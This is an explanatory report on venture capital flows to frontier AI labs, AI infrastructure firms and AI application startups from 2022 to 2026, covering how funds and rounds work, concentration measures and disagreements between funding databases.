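# How venture capital has been divided between frontier AI labs, infrastructure companies and application startups since 2022

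## What are frontier labs, infrastructure companies and application startups, and how does venture capital fund them?

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares, hoping for a large gain when a company is sold or lists on a stock market. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing part of that money has gone to the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The rest has gone to thousands of other AI startups and to startups outside AI.

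The industry centres on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Developers can build many different products on a single model. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) divide the making of a foundation model into two steps. Pretraining produces the model and requires a great deal of computing power, data and skilled labour. Fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular task using examples chosen for that task.

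A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains foundation models at or near the highest level of capability. An infrastructure company sells what AI developers use to build and run models, such as chip rental, data tools, model hosting or developer software. An application company sells a finished product for a particular task, usually built on another company's model. The categories partly overlap. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public and Anthropic sells a programming assistant, Claude Code, so both labs also compete with application companies.

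### From a lawyer's question down to the chip

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, divides the industry into five layers. From the bottom up, they are computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The paper puts data tools below models because training data goes into a model before anyone can use it. Other tools, such as software for hosting and testing finished models, belong above the model layer, and the table places all tools there.

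| Layer | What companies in it sell | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Finished products for one kind of work | Harvey (law), Abridge (medicine), Cursor (programming) |
| Tools | Training data, model hosting, developer software | Scale AI, Hugging Face |
| Foundation models | Use of a model, by subscription or by volume | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Cloud computing | Data centres and rented chips | Amazon, Microsoft, Lambda |
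| Chips | Processors and memory | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC |

When a lawyer asks Harvey to find the unusual clauses in a lease, Harvey's software sends the question, the text of the lease and added instructions to a model. For most of the company's history, this was a model rented from a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The law firm pays Harvey, and Harvey pays the lab by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. If the product works as an agent, with the model taking many steps on its own before it answers, one question can lead to dozens of calls to the model, and Harvey pays for each of them.

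The model runs on chips in a data centre that the lab mostly rents. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda among Anthropic's suppliers. The cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia or AMD, or design their own. Nvidia pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC buys its most advanced machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Money passes down this chain through contracts that may run for years.

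The share passed down at each step varies a good deal. Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to about minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report with one unnamed source, cited in Constantin (2026), *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*. Harvey went from spending about 50 cents to serve each dollar of sales to spending about $1.50, mostly because customers were using its agents far more and the labs charged for the extra use.

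Anthropic, one layer down, had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. By Kahn's figures, it spent $2.4 billion (about 15% of revenue) on running models for customers and $9.7 billion (about 60%) on computing for research and development. Its customers can mostly cut their usage or leave at little notice, but Anthropic has far less freedom with its suppliers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by November 2026 it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. One reason to sign so far ahead is that computing power rented at short notice costs Anthropic significantly more.

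An application company can also avoid paying a lab for its model by building on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt it. In August 2026 Harvey released its own model, made by further training Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The training took two months on about 150 Nvidia chips, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). Harvey's margin turned positive again after that release and other changes to how it used AI. It still had to pay for chips, so money still went to infrastructure companies, but without passing through a lab.

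### Frontier models without venture capital

Google and Meta also train frontier models, but venture figures don't list either company as a recipient. Google's models come from Google DeepMind, which Google owns outright. Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, and the analyst Nick Patience places it at the frontier beside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in his newsletter, *Patience on AI* (2026). Both companies pay for this work largely from advertising profits. The spending doesn't involve buying new shares in a startup, so databases have no funding round to record.

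The same thing happens when a larger company absorbs a lab. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, raised venture money under its own name until it became part of SpaceX, which has since listed its shares. Its spending on training models is now part of a listed company's spending. Venture funding for frontier labs could therefore fall while total spending on frontier models rises, and this would not be visible from venture data alone.

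### How a venture investment works

A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, which promise money that the firm draws on over several years as it finds companies to back. The firm typically charges around 2% of the fund a year and keeps around a fifth of any profit. A fund usually runs for about ten years, by which time it should have turned its shares into cash. The industry calls promised money that firms have not yet invested "dry powder". Kyle Stanford of the data company PitchBook found in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) that funds of $500 million or more hold more than half of the dry powder in the United States, though they make up only 6.1% of funds closed since 2018.

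Startups sell shares in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product. Series A, B, C and so on follow, usually at a rising share price if the company is doing well, and the last rounds can raise more than all the earlier ones combined. A round of $100 million or more is called a megadeal.

In each round, the company and the investor agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the investment. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the investment, and the investor's share of the company is the investment divided by the post-money valuation.

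Suppose a startup's founders hold 8 million shares. A seed fund invests $2 million at a pre-money valuation of $8 million, or $1 a share. The company issues the fund 2 million new shares, which gives it 20% of the company, and the post-money valuation is $10 million. Later, a second fund invests $10 million in a Series A round at a pre-money valuation of $40 million. With 10 million shares in existence, the price is now $4 a share, so the second fund receives 2.5 million new shares, or 20% of the new total of 12.5 million. The seed fund still has 2 million shares, but its stake has fallen from 20% to 16%, and the founders' stake has fallen from 80% to 64%. This reduction in existing shareholders' percentages is called dilution. It doesn't necessarily reduce the value of their stakes. The seed fund's 16% is worth $8 million on paper, four times what the fund paid.

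The seed fund's gain is still only on paper, because nobody has yet paid the fund anything. The $50 million post-money valuation is extrapolated from the price that one investor paid for a fifth of the company. For this reason, PitchBook's *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (2026) excludes markups and counts only the returns that investors have realised.

Investors turn their shares into money at an exit, when the company is sold or listed. If a buyer pays $300 million for the example startup, the seed fund's 16% brings in $48 million, or 24 times its investment, and the Series A fund gets six times its investment. The proceeds of a poor sale are divided differently because venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them take back their original investment before ordinary shareholders get anything. At a price of $25 million, the Series A fund's 20% would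 be worth $5 million, so it would take back its $10 million instead, leaving $15 million for the founders and the seed fund.

The AI industry had both kinds of exit in the summer of 2026. SpaceX listed its shares in June and days later agreed to buy Anysphere, the startup that makes Cursor, for $60 billion (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The deal closed in August. SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, so Cursor's investors exchanged their private stock for listed stock and got cash only when they sold it.

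### Why a few investments earn most of the money

Stanford reports that around 80% of venture investments return between nothing and the original stake, while fewer than 5% return 20 times the stake or more. An older data set, covering different deals and years, also shows that most investments lose money. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, studied more than 21,000 financings up to 2013 and found that 65% failed to return the money put in, as the venture investor Seth Levine reported in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (2014).

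Investors call this pattern a power law, meaning that a few outcomes account for most of the total. One cause is that an investor can lose only the amount invested, while the possible gain has no limit. Another is that growth compounds. After six years, a company that doubles its sales every year has sales 64 times their starting level, compared with about three times for one that grows by 20% a year. Success also attracts staff, customers and further funding, which widens the gap.

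Levine's rule of thumb, in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (2020), is that a fund aims to return at least three times its limited partners' money after fees, which takes about 3.5 times before fees. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $4 million into each of 25 companies, and 20 of them return 40% of the stake on average, four return five times the stake, and one returns 20 times, which fits Stanford's distribution. The fund collects $32 million, $80 million and $80 million from the three groups, for a total of $192 million, well short of the $350 million it needs. If the other returns stayed the same, the best company would have to return about 60 times its stake to close the gap. Levine comes to a similar conclusion using his own numbers. He finds that without an outlier of 50 times or more, a fund needs a run of tenfold returns that hardly anyone can produce.

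So a venture investor has good reason to accept many failures for a chance at one enormous success, and to worry more about missing the best company than about backing a bad one. Larger funds need larger successes. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a California firm, raised $9 billion in new funds in 2025. To return 3.5 times that amount, the funds would have to collect $31.5 billion. If they owned a tenth of each company at exit, the companies would have to be worth $315 billion in total, and very few startups could account for a meaningful share of that. Large funds may well settle for a lower multiple, and Stanford cautions that his percentages come from a fairly diversified market and would probably shift in a concentrated one. Large multiples are also harder to earn for investors who buy in late. A share bought when a company is worth $500 billion returns 20 times its price only if the company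 reaches $10 trillion.

### Two measures of concentration

The top-k share is the fraction of all money in a period that went to the k largest recipients. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use, adds up the squares of every company's percentage share. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The index runs from close to zero, when there are many tiny companies, to 10,000, when a single company has everything.

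Here are two invented markets, each with five companies that have raised $100 million in all.

| Company | Market 1: share | Squared | Market 2: share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2,500 | 29% | 841 |
| B | 20% | 400 | 28% | 784 |
| C | 15% | 225 | 28% | 784 |
| D | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| E | 5% | 25 | 5% | 25 |
| **Top-3 share** | **85%** | | **85%** | |
| **Index** | | **3,250** | | **2,534** |

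The top-3 share is identical, but the index is higher in Market 1 because one company there has half the money. Five equal companies would give an index of 2,000. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

The index can be low even when one company takes a large share of venture capital. If one company raises 30% of all the money and 700 others raise 0.1% each, the index is 900 for the large company plus 7 for the rest, or 907, which is far below the agencies' mark. Calculating the index also requires every recipient's share, while the top-k share requires only the amounts raised by the largest few and the total, which data companies tend to publish. Stanford's version of the top-k share counts deals. The ten largest took 38.9% of the money invested in US startups in the first nine months of 2025. A company that raises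 twice in a year can appear twice, so the top-10 share of deals can differ from the top-10 share of companies.

### Funding, sales and control

Both measures work on any kind of share, and three kinds matter here. Funding concentration is about who raises the money, market concentration is about who makes the sales, and concentration of control is about who decides how the most capable systems get built and who may use them.

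Concentration of venture funding, of model sales and of control over models can differ completely. Meta raises no venture capital, and Patience judges that it makes no money directly from its new models, so it would have no share in a table of venture funding and almost none in a table of model sales. Yet Meta alone decides who may use Muse Wonder. It gave up most of that power over another model, Muse Spark Open, when it published the weights three days later. The choice of measure also matters within one kind of concentration. Vipra and Korinek ranked chatbots by visits to their websites in July 2023, with OpenAI far in front, and separately ranked labs by valuation. Website visits don't measure sales, and a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn in the future.

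A company can also give votes and claims on its profits to different people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, sets out a structure in which a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares with the same economic rights as those offered to the public.

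## How has the money been divided since 2022?

AI companies received a little over a third of the venture money invested in US startups in 2022 and 86% in the first half of 2026. Two data series cover most of the years between. PitchBook tracks US startups and publishes its data with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body. Crunchbase tracks startups worldwide and, for 2024 and 2025, separates companies that build foundation models from other AI companies.

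| Period | All US venture | US AI | AI share | US AI deals | World AI | World foundation model companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 36% | 5,220 | – | – |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 42% | 4,965 | 65 | – |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 54% | 5,840 | 114 | 31 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 65% | 6,827 | 211 | 87 |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 86% | 3,258 | – | 217 (OpenAI and Anthropic only) |

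Amounts are in billions of dollars. The US columns come from *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). Crunchbase's yearly AI totals come from *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026), and the 2025 foundation model figure of $87 billion comes from The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*. That figure was 180% higher than in 2024, which puts 2024 at about $31 billion, or 27% of that year's AI total. PitchBook and Crunchbase define AI differently, so Crunchbase's world total for 2023 can be smaller than PitchBook's US total.

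### 2022 and 2023

Investors were already putting a lot of money into AI before ChatGPT, but very little of it went to generative AI companies like OpenAI, whose systems produce text, images or code. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, using data from the research firm Preqin, finds that AI companies received 30% of the world's venture capital in 2022. Generative AI companies raised only $2.8 billion, about 2% of the AI total. ChatGPT came out too late in the year to affect these figures.

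In 2023 generative AI companies raised $15.3 billion by the same count, more than five times as much. By PitchBook's figures, total US venture investment fell by 30% that year. Investment in AI as a whole fell by 16% and investment in everything else by 37%, so AI's share rose.

The labs' rounds ran against this trend. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI over several years. Inflection AI, a California lab that made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June, partly from Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion in September, and Google promised it up to $2 billion in October. These sums were unusually large. Struta (2025), using data from S&P Global, another data company, reports that the average generative AI round was $33 million in 2022, $133 million in 2023 and $407 million in 2024. The number of rounds fell from 273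 in 2023 to 171 in 2024.

Raising a lot of money early didn't guarantee that a startup would stay among the leaders. At the start of 2024, S&P Global listed 14 leading generative AI startups, most of them model developers. In *Generative AI funding* (2026), it judged that nine of the 14 had stalled and been overtaken by others. Three of the ten best funded had gone bankrupt, shrunk to a shell or lost their key staff to a larger company. Inflection, for example, lost two of its three founders and most of its employees to Microsoft in March 2024, nine months after raising $1.3 billion.

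### 2024 and 2025

From 2024 the chronology of large lab rounds is mostly a chronology of three companies.

| Date | Lab | Amount | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| November 2024 | Anthropic (from Amazon) | $4 billion | not disclosed |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | not disclosed |
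| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| November 2025 | Anthropic (from Microsoft and Nvidia) | up to $15 billion | not disclosed |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | not disclosed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |

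The four 2024 rounds in the table total $22.6 billion, nearly three quarters of the $31 billion that Crunchbase's figures imply for all foundation model companies that year. Anthropic and OpenAI also raised smaller rounds that the table leaves out. S&P Global counted 15 rounds for Anthropic in the four years to February 2026.

Crunchbase's early count for 2025, reported in Venture Capital Journal's *Funding for AI dominated in VC in 2025*, was $203 billion for all AI startups, with 40%, or about $81 billion, going to foundation model companies. Its final report, released with the conference organiser HumanX on January 31, 2026, increased the total to $211 billion and the foundation model companies' share to $87 billion, or 41%. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $58.5 billion of the $87 billion, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026), leaving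 $28.5 billion for all other foundation model companies, including xAI and the French lab Mistral.

Foundation model companies' share of AI funding rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about two fifths in 2025, while total AI funding grew by 85%. Subtracting their funding from the total leaves $83 billion for other AI companies in 2024 and $124 billion in 2025, an increase of about half.

### 2026 by quarter

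Venture capital investment reached a record in the first quarter of 2026. Crunchbase at first estimated it at about $300 billion worldwide, with $188 billion going to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Waymo, the self-driving car company that Alphabet controls. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) put the total at $330.9 billion, up from $128.6 billion in the previous quarter. KPMG's previous record was $210.8 billion, in the last quarter of 2021, so the four companies' $188 billion was almost as much as all the world's startups had raised in that quarter.

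| 2026 | Crunchbase, world | CB Insights, world | PitchBook, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 305 | 291 | 267 |
| Second quarter | 205 | 220 | 146 |
| Third quarter | 159 | 187 | 103 |

Figures are in billions of dollars. Crunchbase's figures for the first two quarters come from Riley (2026), *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*, and its third-quarter figure comes from International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). CB Insights, a third database company, gave a nine-month total of $698.3 billion and a fall of 14.8% between the second and third quarters, according to Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Its figures for the first two quarters are calculated from those numbers. The US column uses the $267.2 billion in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) for the first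 quarter, and the later quarters are calculated by subtraction from PitchBook's half-year and nine-month totals. KPMG counted $170.9 billion for the third quarter, between the Crunchbase and CB Insights figures, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

All of these series fall steeply through the year because a few enormous rounds in the first half were not repeated. OpenAI's $122 billion round and Anthropic's rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion, all listed in the table above, total $217 billion, or 43% of the startup funding that Crunchbase recorded worldwide in that half. Excluding rounds above $15 billion, Crunchbase's total rose from $117 billion in the first quarter to $140 billion in the second and $159 billion in the third, while the full total halved.

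The number of large rounds also grew. Crunchbase counted 14 companies that raised $1 billion or more in the first quarter, 16 in the second and a record 27 in the third. The 16 in the second quarter took 53% of all funding, mostly because of Anthropic, and the 27 in the third quarter took about a third. Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, and Safe Superintelligence, a lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $5 billion each in the third quarter. CB Insights also counts another $10 billion raised by OpenAI that quarter, which would make it the largest recipient again.

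Newer labs account for some of this spread. Crunchbase classed seven of the sixteen companies in the second quarter as frontier labs, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot, the British startup Ineffable Intelligence, and Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos backs. Crunchbase uses the term more loosely than most people in the industry would, since a lab can raise a billion dollars well before it has a model that competes with OpenAI's. Even so, half of all capital in the third quarter went to companies founded since 2022.

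AI's share of global venture funding also fell, from above 70% in the second quarter to 64% in the third, when AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion Crunchbase counted. A year earlier the share was about half. In the United States, AI companies received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested over nine months, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Subtracting the first-half figures leaves AI with roughly $71 billion of the $103 billion invested in the third quarter, or 69%. This estimate would be off if PitchBook has since revised its first-half figures, as it often does, but it shows a decline, as Crunchbase's data does.

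### Most of the dollars, fewer than half the deals

AI companies took 65% of the dollars invested in US startups in 2025 and 86% in the first half of 2026. Their share of deals was 43% in both periods, so the whole increase in their share of dollars came from the size of their rounds.

Six of those rounds made up 73% of all AI deal value in the half. The five largest US deals of the first quarter, which went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks, were worth $195.6 billion (PitchBook-NVCA first-quarter report, 2026). Anthropic's $65 billion round in May brought the total to $260.6 billion. The remaining 3,252 AI deals shared $95.3 billion, an average of about $29 million each. Startups outside AI raised $56.8 billion in roughly 4,300 deals, an average of about $13 million.

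Without the six deals, AI's share of US venture dollars falls from 86% to 63%. AI companies outside the top six still raised about twice as much per deal as other startups. But PitchBook's AI category is broad enough to include the payments company Stripe, so the 63% doesn't measure the share going to companies whose main product is AI.

The average venture deal is a poor measure of what a typical company raises. CB Insights found that the average startup deal worldwide grew from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, while the median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million. Over those nine months, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $227 billion, close to a third of all venture funding and 46% of the funding that went to AI.

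### How much went to infrastructure and applications?

No source gives a consistent breakdown by layer from 2022 to 2026. PitchBook's yearly series doesn't separate the layers. Crunchbase separated foundation model companies in 2024 and 2025 and gave fuller categories for 2025. S&P Global has the longest series, but it covers only generative AI and its suppliers, and it counts OpenAI and Anthropic as "applications". Its reports also give a figure for applications without the labs for 2023, 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, and subtracting this from the applications total gives the labs' funding.

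| Period | Labs | Other generative AI applications | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 19 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 29.5 | 7.7 | 30.3 |
| January to September 2025 | 64.8 | 8.8 | 27.5 |

The figures, in billions of dollars, come mainly from Struta (October 2025). The lab and infrastructure figures for 2023 come from his January article, and S&P Global has since revised its data, for example raising its figure for 2024 infrastructure funding from almost $26 billion to $30.3 billion. *S&P: Funding for GenAI Applications Nearly Tripled in 2025* (Winslow) reports full-year 2025 funding of more than $95 billion for labs and applications together and $35 billion for infrastructure.

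S&P Global and Crunchbase have similar totals for funding of the labs in 2024, with S&P Global at $29.5 billion and Crunchbase at $31 billion. This is fairly reassuring, since the largest rounds are public and hard to miss.

Crunchbase and S&P Global differ much more on applications than on infrastructure. Of the $211 billion in AI funding that Crunchbase counted for 2025, 41% went to foundation models, 19% (about $40 billion) to infrastructure such as data labelling and cloud services, 15% (about $32 billion) to AI software, and 11% (about $23 billion) to robotics and defence. The remaining $29 billion or so falls outside these categories. S&P Global's infrastructure figure is similar, at $35 billion, but it counted only $8.8 billion for applications outside the labs by September. The main reason is probably that Crunchbase includes any software company built around AI, while S&P Global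 includes only those selling generative AI. Applications therefore received between about 9% and 15% of AI money in 2025, depending on the definition.

The OECD uses a third classification, which gives a very different picture. It reports that AI companies in "IT infrastructure and hosting" raised $47.4 billion in 2024 and $109.3 billion in 2025, and that generative AI companies raised $35.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI's $40 billion round was larger than the whole generative AI category, so the OECD must have counted much of the labs' money in other categories, most likely infrastructure. The $109.3 billion should therefore not be treated as a measure of funding for data centres and chips.

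There is even less data on the split by layer for 2026. The closest source is *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026), which puts funding for S&P Global's "applications" category, including the labs, at $217.7 billion for the first half, more than twice the total for 2025. It describes funding outside the foundation model companies as stable.

### The largest infrastructure rounds

Infrastructure funding took off a year after lab funding, more than quadrupling between 2023 and 2024. By S&P Global's figures, it slightly exceeded lab funding in 2024. Struta attributes much of the growth to billion-dollar rounds at Databricks and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing time on Nvidia chips. In the first half of 2025, labs and applications together raised four times as much as infrastructure, Struta told Fierce Network (*Applications in focus as GenAI funding growth skyrockets*).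 OpenAI's $40 billion accounts for most of the change from 2024.

Several kinds of infrastructure company have raised large rounds. Databricks leads among sellers of data tools. It had raised $22.4 billion by June 2026, according to PitchBook, and raised another $5 billion in the third quarter. Neoclouds, which rent out chips, have become the most frequent large borrowers and issuers of shares. In the third quarter of 2026, the American data centre company Crusoe raised $3.9 billion, the British operator Nscale raised $2.4 billion and the cloud platform Fluidstack raised $1.5 billion. Chip designers such as Cerebras have also raised large rounds. Baseten, which hosts other companies' models, raised at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

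Databricks, Crusoe, Nscale and Fluidstack raised a combined $12.8 billion in one quarter, nearly twice what S&P Global counted for all generative AI infrastructure in 2023. 虎嗅网's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese review of where US venture money went in 2026, describes the third quarter as the one in which investors bought capacity, with most of the 27 rounds of $1 billion or more going towards data centres, chips and electricity. Crunchbase's figures also fit this description. Aerospace, robotics, data centre, semiconductor and energy companies each raised $10 billion or more as a category that quarter, though a company can belong to more than one category.

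Venture figures also understate how much capital infrastructure companies use, because the neoclouds borrow heavily against their chips and venture totals leave out loans.

### The largest application rounds

Application companies raised less than either of the other two groups, though their funding has grown quickly. S&P Global counted $3.1 billion raised by generative AI applications outside the labs in 2023 and $7.7 billion in 2024, and the total for the first nine months of 2025 was already higher than for all of 2024. Their share of the money stayed near a tenth throughout. Together they raised $19.5 billion from January 2023 to September 2025, slightly less than xAI raised in one round in January 2026.

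Programming tools have raised more money than any other kind of application built for a specific job. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, raised $900 million at a $9.9 billion valuation in 2025, and its valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion over that year. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, raised $400 million at a post-money valuation of $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, the largest round that quarter for a company selling AI agents. Anthropic raised $13 billion in the same quarter, more than 30 times as much. Cognition raised at least $1 billion more in the second quarter of 2026, at a $26 billion valuation, and more than $2 billion in the third.

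Struta explains the appeal of coding by saying that businesses can see programmers getting more done. Another, simpler reason may be that the customers are software companies used to buying software. Investors in 2025 were paying for growth, and coding tools were growing.

Investors showed similar interest in health but spread their money across far more companies. AI startups in healthcare raised over $6.7 billion in 254 deals between 2023 and the autumn of 2025, an average of about $26 million a deal, and Struta found no clear winner among them. Hospitals were most interested in tools for paperwork such as billing, and slower to try AI in patient care. Abridge, which writes up doctors' notes from recorded conversations, raised $250 million in February 2025 and $300 million that June. Harvey, the legal company, raised a similar amount, with $300 million in each of the same two months.

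Funding for voice and music came later. James found that audio funding grew faster than funding for any other kind of generative AI in the first half of 2026, mainly because of large investments in ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Suno, which generates songs. Coding and text still received more money in total, and the text category includes the labs' own chatbots.

Companies get harder to sort into layers as they grow. S&P Global's 2026 retrospective lists Perplexity, with nine rounds since 2024 and 62 investors, among the foundation labs. Most people know it as a search product, however, and under the definitions used here it is closer to an application company. Reclassifying Perplexity, or a handful of companies like it, would noticeably change the application totals but hardly affect the labs' totals, which depend almost entirely on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

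## How far can the funding figures be trusted?

Crunchbase, KPMG, PitchBook and CB Insights all recorded the first quarter of 2026 as the largest ever for venture capital, but they disagree about how much startups raised. Estimates of the labs' share vary even more, because they also depend on which companies count as labs and on whether the total covers the world or only the United States.

### Four totals for one quarter

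Crunchbase first put worldwide startup funding in the first quarter of 2026 at $297 billion, according to TechCrunch's *Startup funding shatters all records in Q1* (2026). CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1 2026* (2026) put it at $285.5 billion, and the accounting firm KPMG (2026) put it at $330.9 billion. Crunchbase, CB Insights and KPMG all later raised their totals slightly.

| Source | Covers | First total | Later total |
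|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | World, equity only | 285.5 | about 291 |
| Crunchbase | World | 297 | 305 |
| KPMG | World | 330.9 | 332.9 |
| PitchBook | United States | 267.2 | – |

KPMG's data come from PitchBook, so KPMG's world total and PitchBook's US total are not independent. Subtracting the US total from the world total leaves $63.7 billion for startups outside the United States.

PitchBook counts share purchases in startups with US headquarters, whether the buyer is a venture firm, a corporation or an individual. It also counts rounds that mix shares with loans, but not pure loans, according to the methodology in PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026). CB Insights counts only equity. Their largest disagreement is over xAI, which raised $20 billion by PitchBook's count and $7.5 billion by CB Insights', probably because the other $12.5 billion was debt.

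CB Insights' list of the quarter's ten largest rounds also omits two that KPMG reports, $7 billion for Databricks and $2.6 billion for the betting site Polymarket, although both were larger than the tenth round on the list, at $1.4 billion. Together, xAI, Databricks and Polymarket account for $22.1 billion of the $31.1 billion gap between PitchBook's and CB Insights' US totals. Crunchbase and KPMG use nearly the same amounts for the four largest rounds, so almost all of the gap between their totals comes from smaller ones.

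### From 52% to 73%

OpenAI raised $122 billion in the quarter, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $20 billion, a total of $172 billion. Waymo's $16 billion brings the total to $188 billion. PitchBook reports $195.6 billion for the five largest US deals, but it also includes Databricks and lists Anthropic's round at $30.6 billion.

| Companies included | Share of Crunchbase's world total ($300bn) | Share of KPMG's world total ($330.9bn) | Share of PitchBook's US total ($267.2bn) |
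|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI ($172bn) | 57.3% | 52.0% | 64.4% |
| The same and Waymo ($188bn) | 62.7% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| Five largest US deals ($195.6bn) | 65.2% | 59.1% | 73.2% |

The figures of 52.0% and 73.2% are both correct, but they measure different things. The first is the share of the world's venture capital that went to three frontier labs, based on the largest available total. The second is the share of US venture capital that went to those labs plus Waymo, which sells taxi rides, and Databricks, which sells data software. It measures how concentrated the US market was, so it can include companies that aren't frontier labs. Of the 21 percentage points between the figures, about 12 come from leaving the rest of the world out of the total and about 9 from adding Waymo and Databricks.

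A widely repeated figure of 65% is harder to defend. An algeriatech.news article reporting Crunchbase's data gives it as the share of four rounds worth $188 billion in a world total of $300 billion. Those amounts give 62.7%, or 63.3% with the unrounded total of $297 billion, which matches the 63% in another algeriatech.news article. A 65% share would require a world total of about $289 billion or four rounds worth $195 billion. Dividing PitchBook's total for five deals by Crunchbase's world total does give 65.2%, but that mixes two databases and adds a fifth company, and there is no evidence that anyone calculated the figure this way.

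### Promises, instalments and repeats

All of these shares count announced rounds as money received, but investors often pay in tranches, instalments that may depend on conditions. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, a figure Verdict also reported. The other $35 billion depended on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone.

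Crunchbase recorded $110 billion for OpenAI in February, before the round closed at $122 billion. Fortune (2026) used that figure to report that three companies took 83% of the month's venture funding. Excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion from both the labs' funding and the world total lowers the three labs' share of the quarter's funding from 57.3% to 51.7% using Crunchbase's total, and from 52.0% to 46.3% using KPMG's. An investor that sells computing may also provide part of its investment as credit for its own services, which would be counted in dollars like any other investment.

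New rounds can also include money that investors have already promised. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its $65 billion round in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. Amazon had announced $5 billion of this in April, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in February that its $30 billion round that month included part of the investment that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced earlier.

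Adding up announcements would therefore count some money twice. The five Anthropic rounds in the earlier table of lab rounds total $127 billion, including the full $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia promised. But PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) puts everything Anthropic had raised by the end of June, including rounds missing from the table, at $124.3 billion. PitchBook seems to have removed at least some of the overlap.

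The date assigned to a large round can also change a quarter's total. KPMG published three very different figures for the second quarter of 2025:

- $112 billion in October 2025, in a release by KPMG (2025)
- $165.0 billion in April 2026, in the first-quarter report from KPMG
- $127.5 billion in July 2026, in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026)

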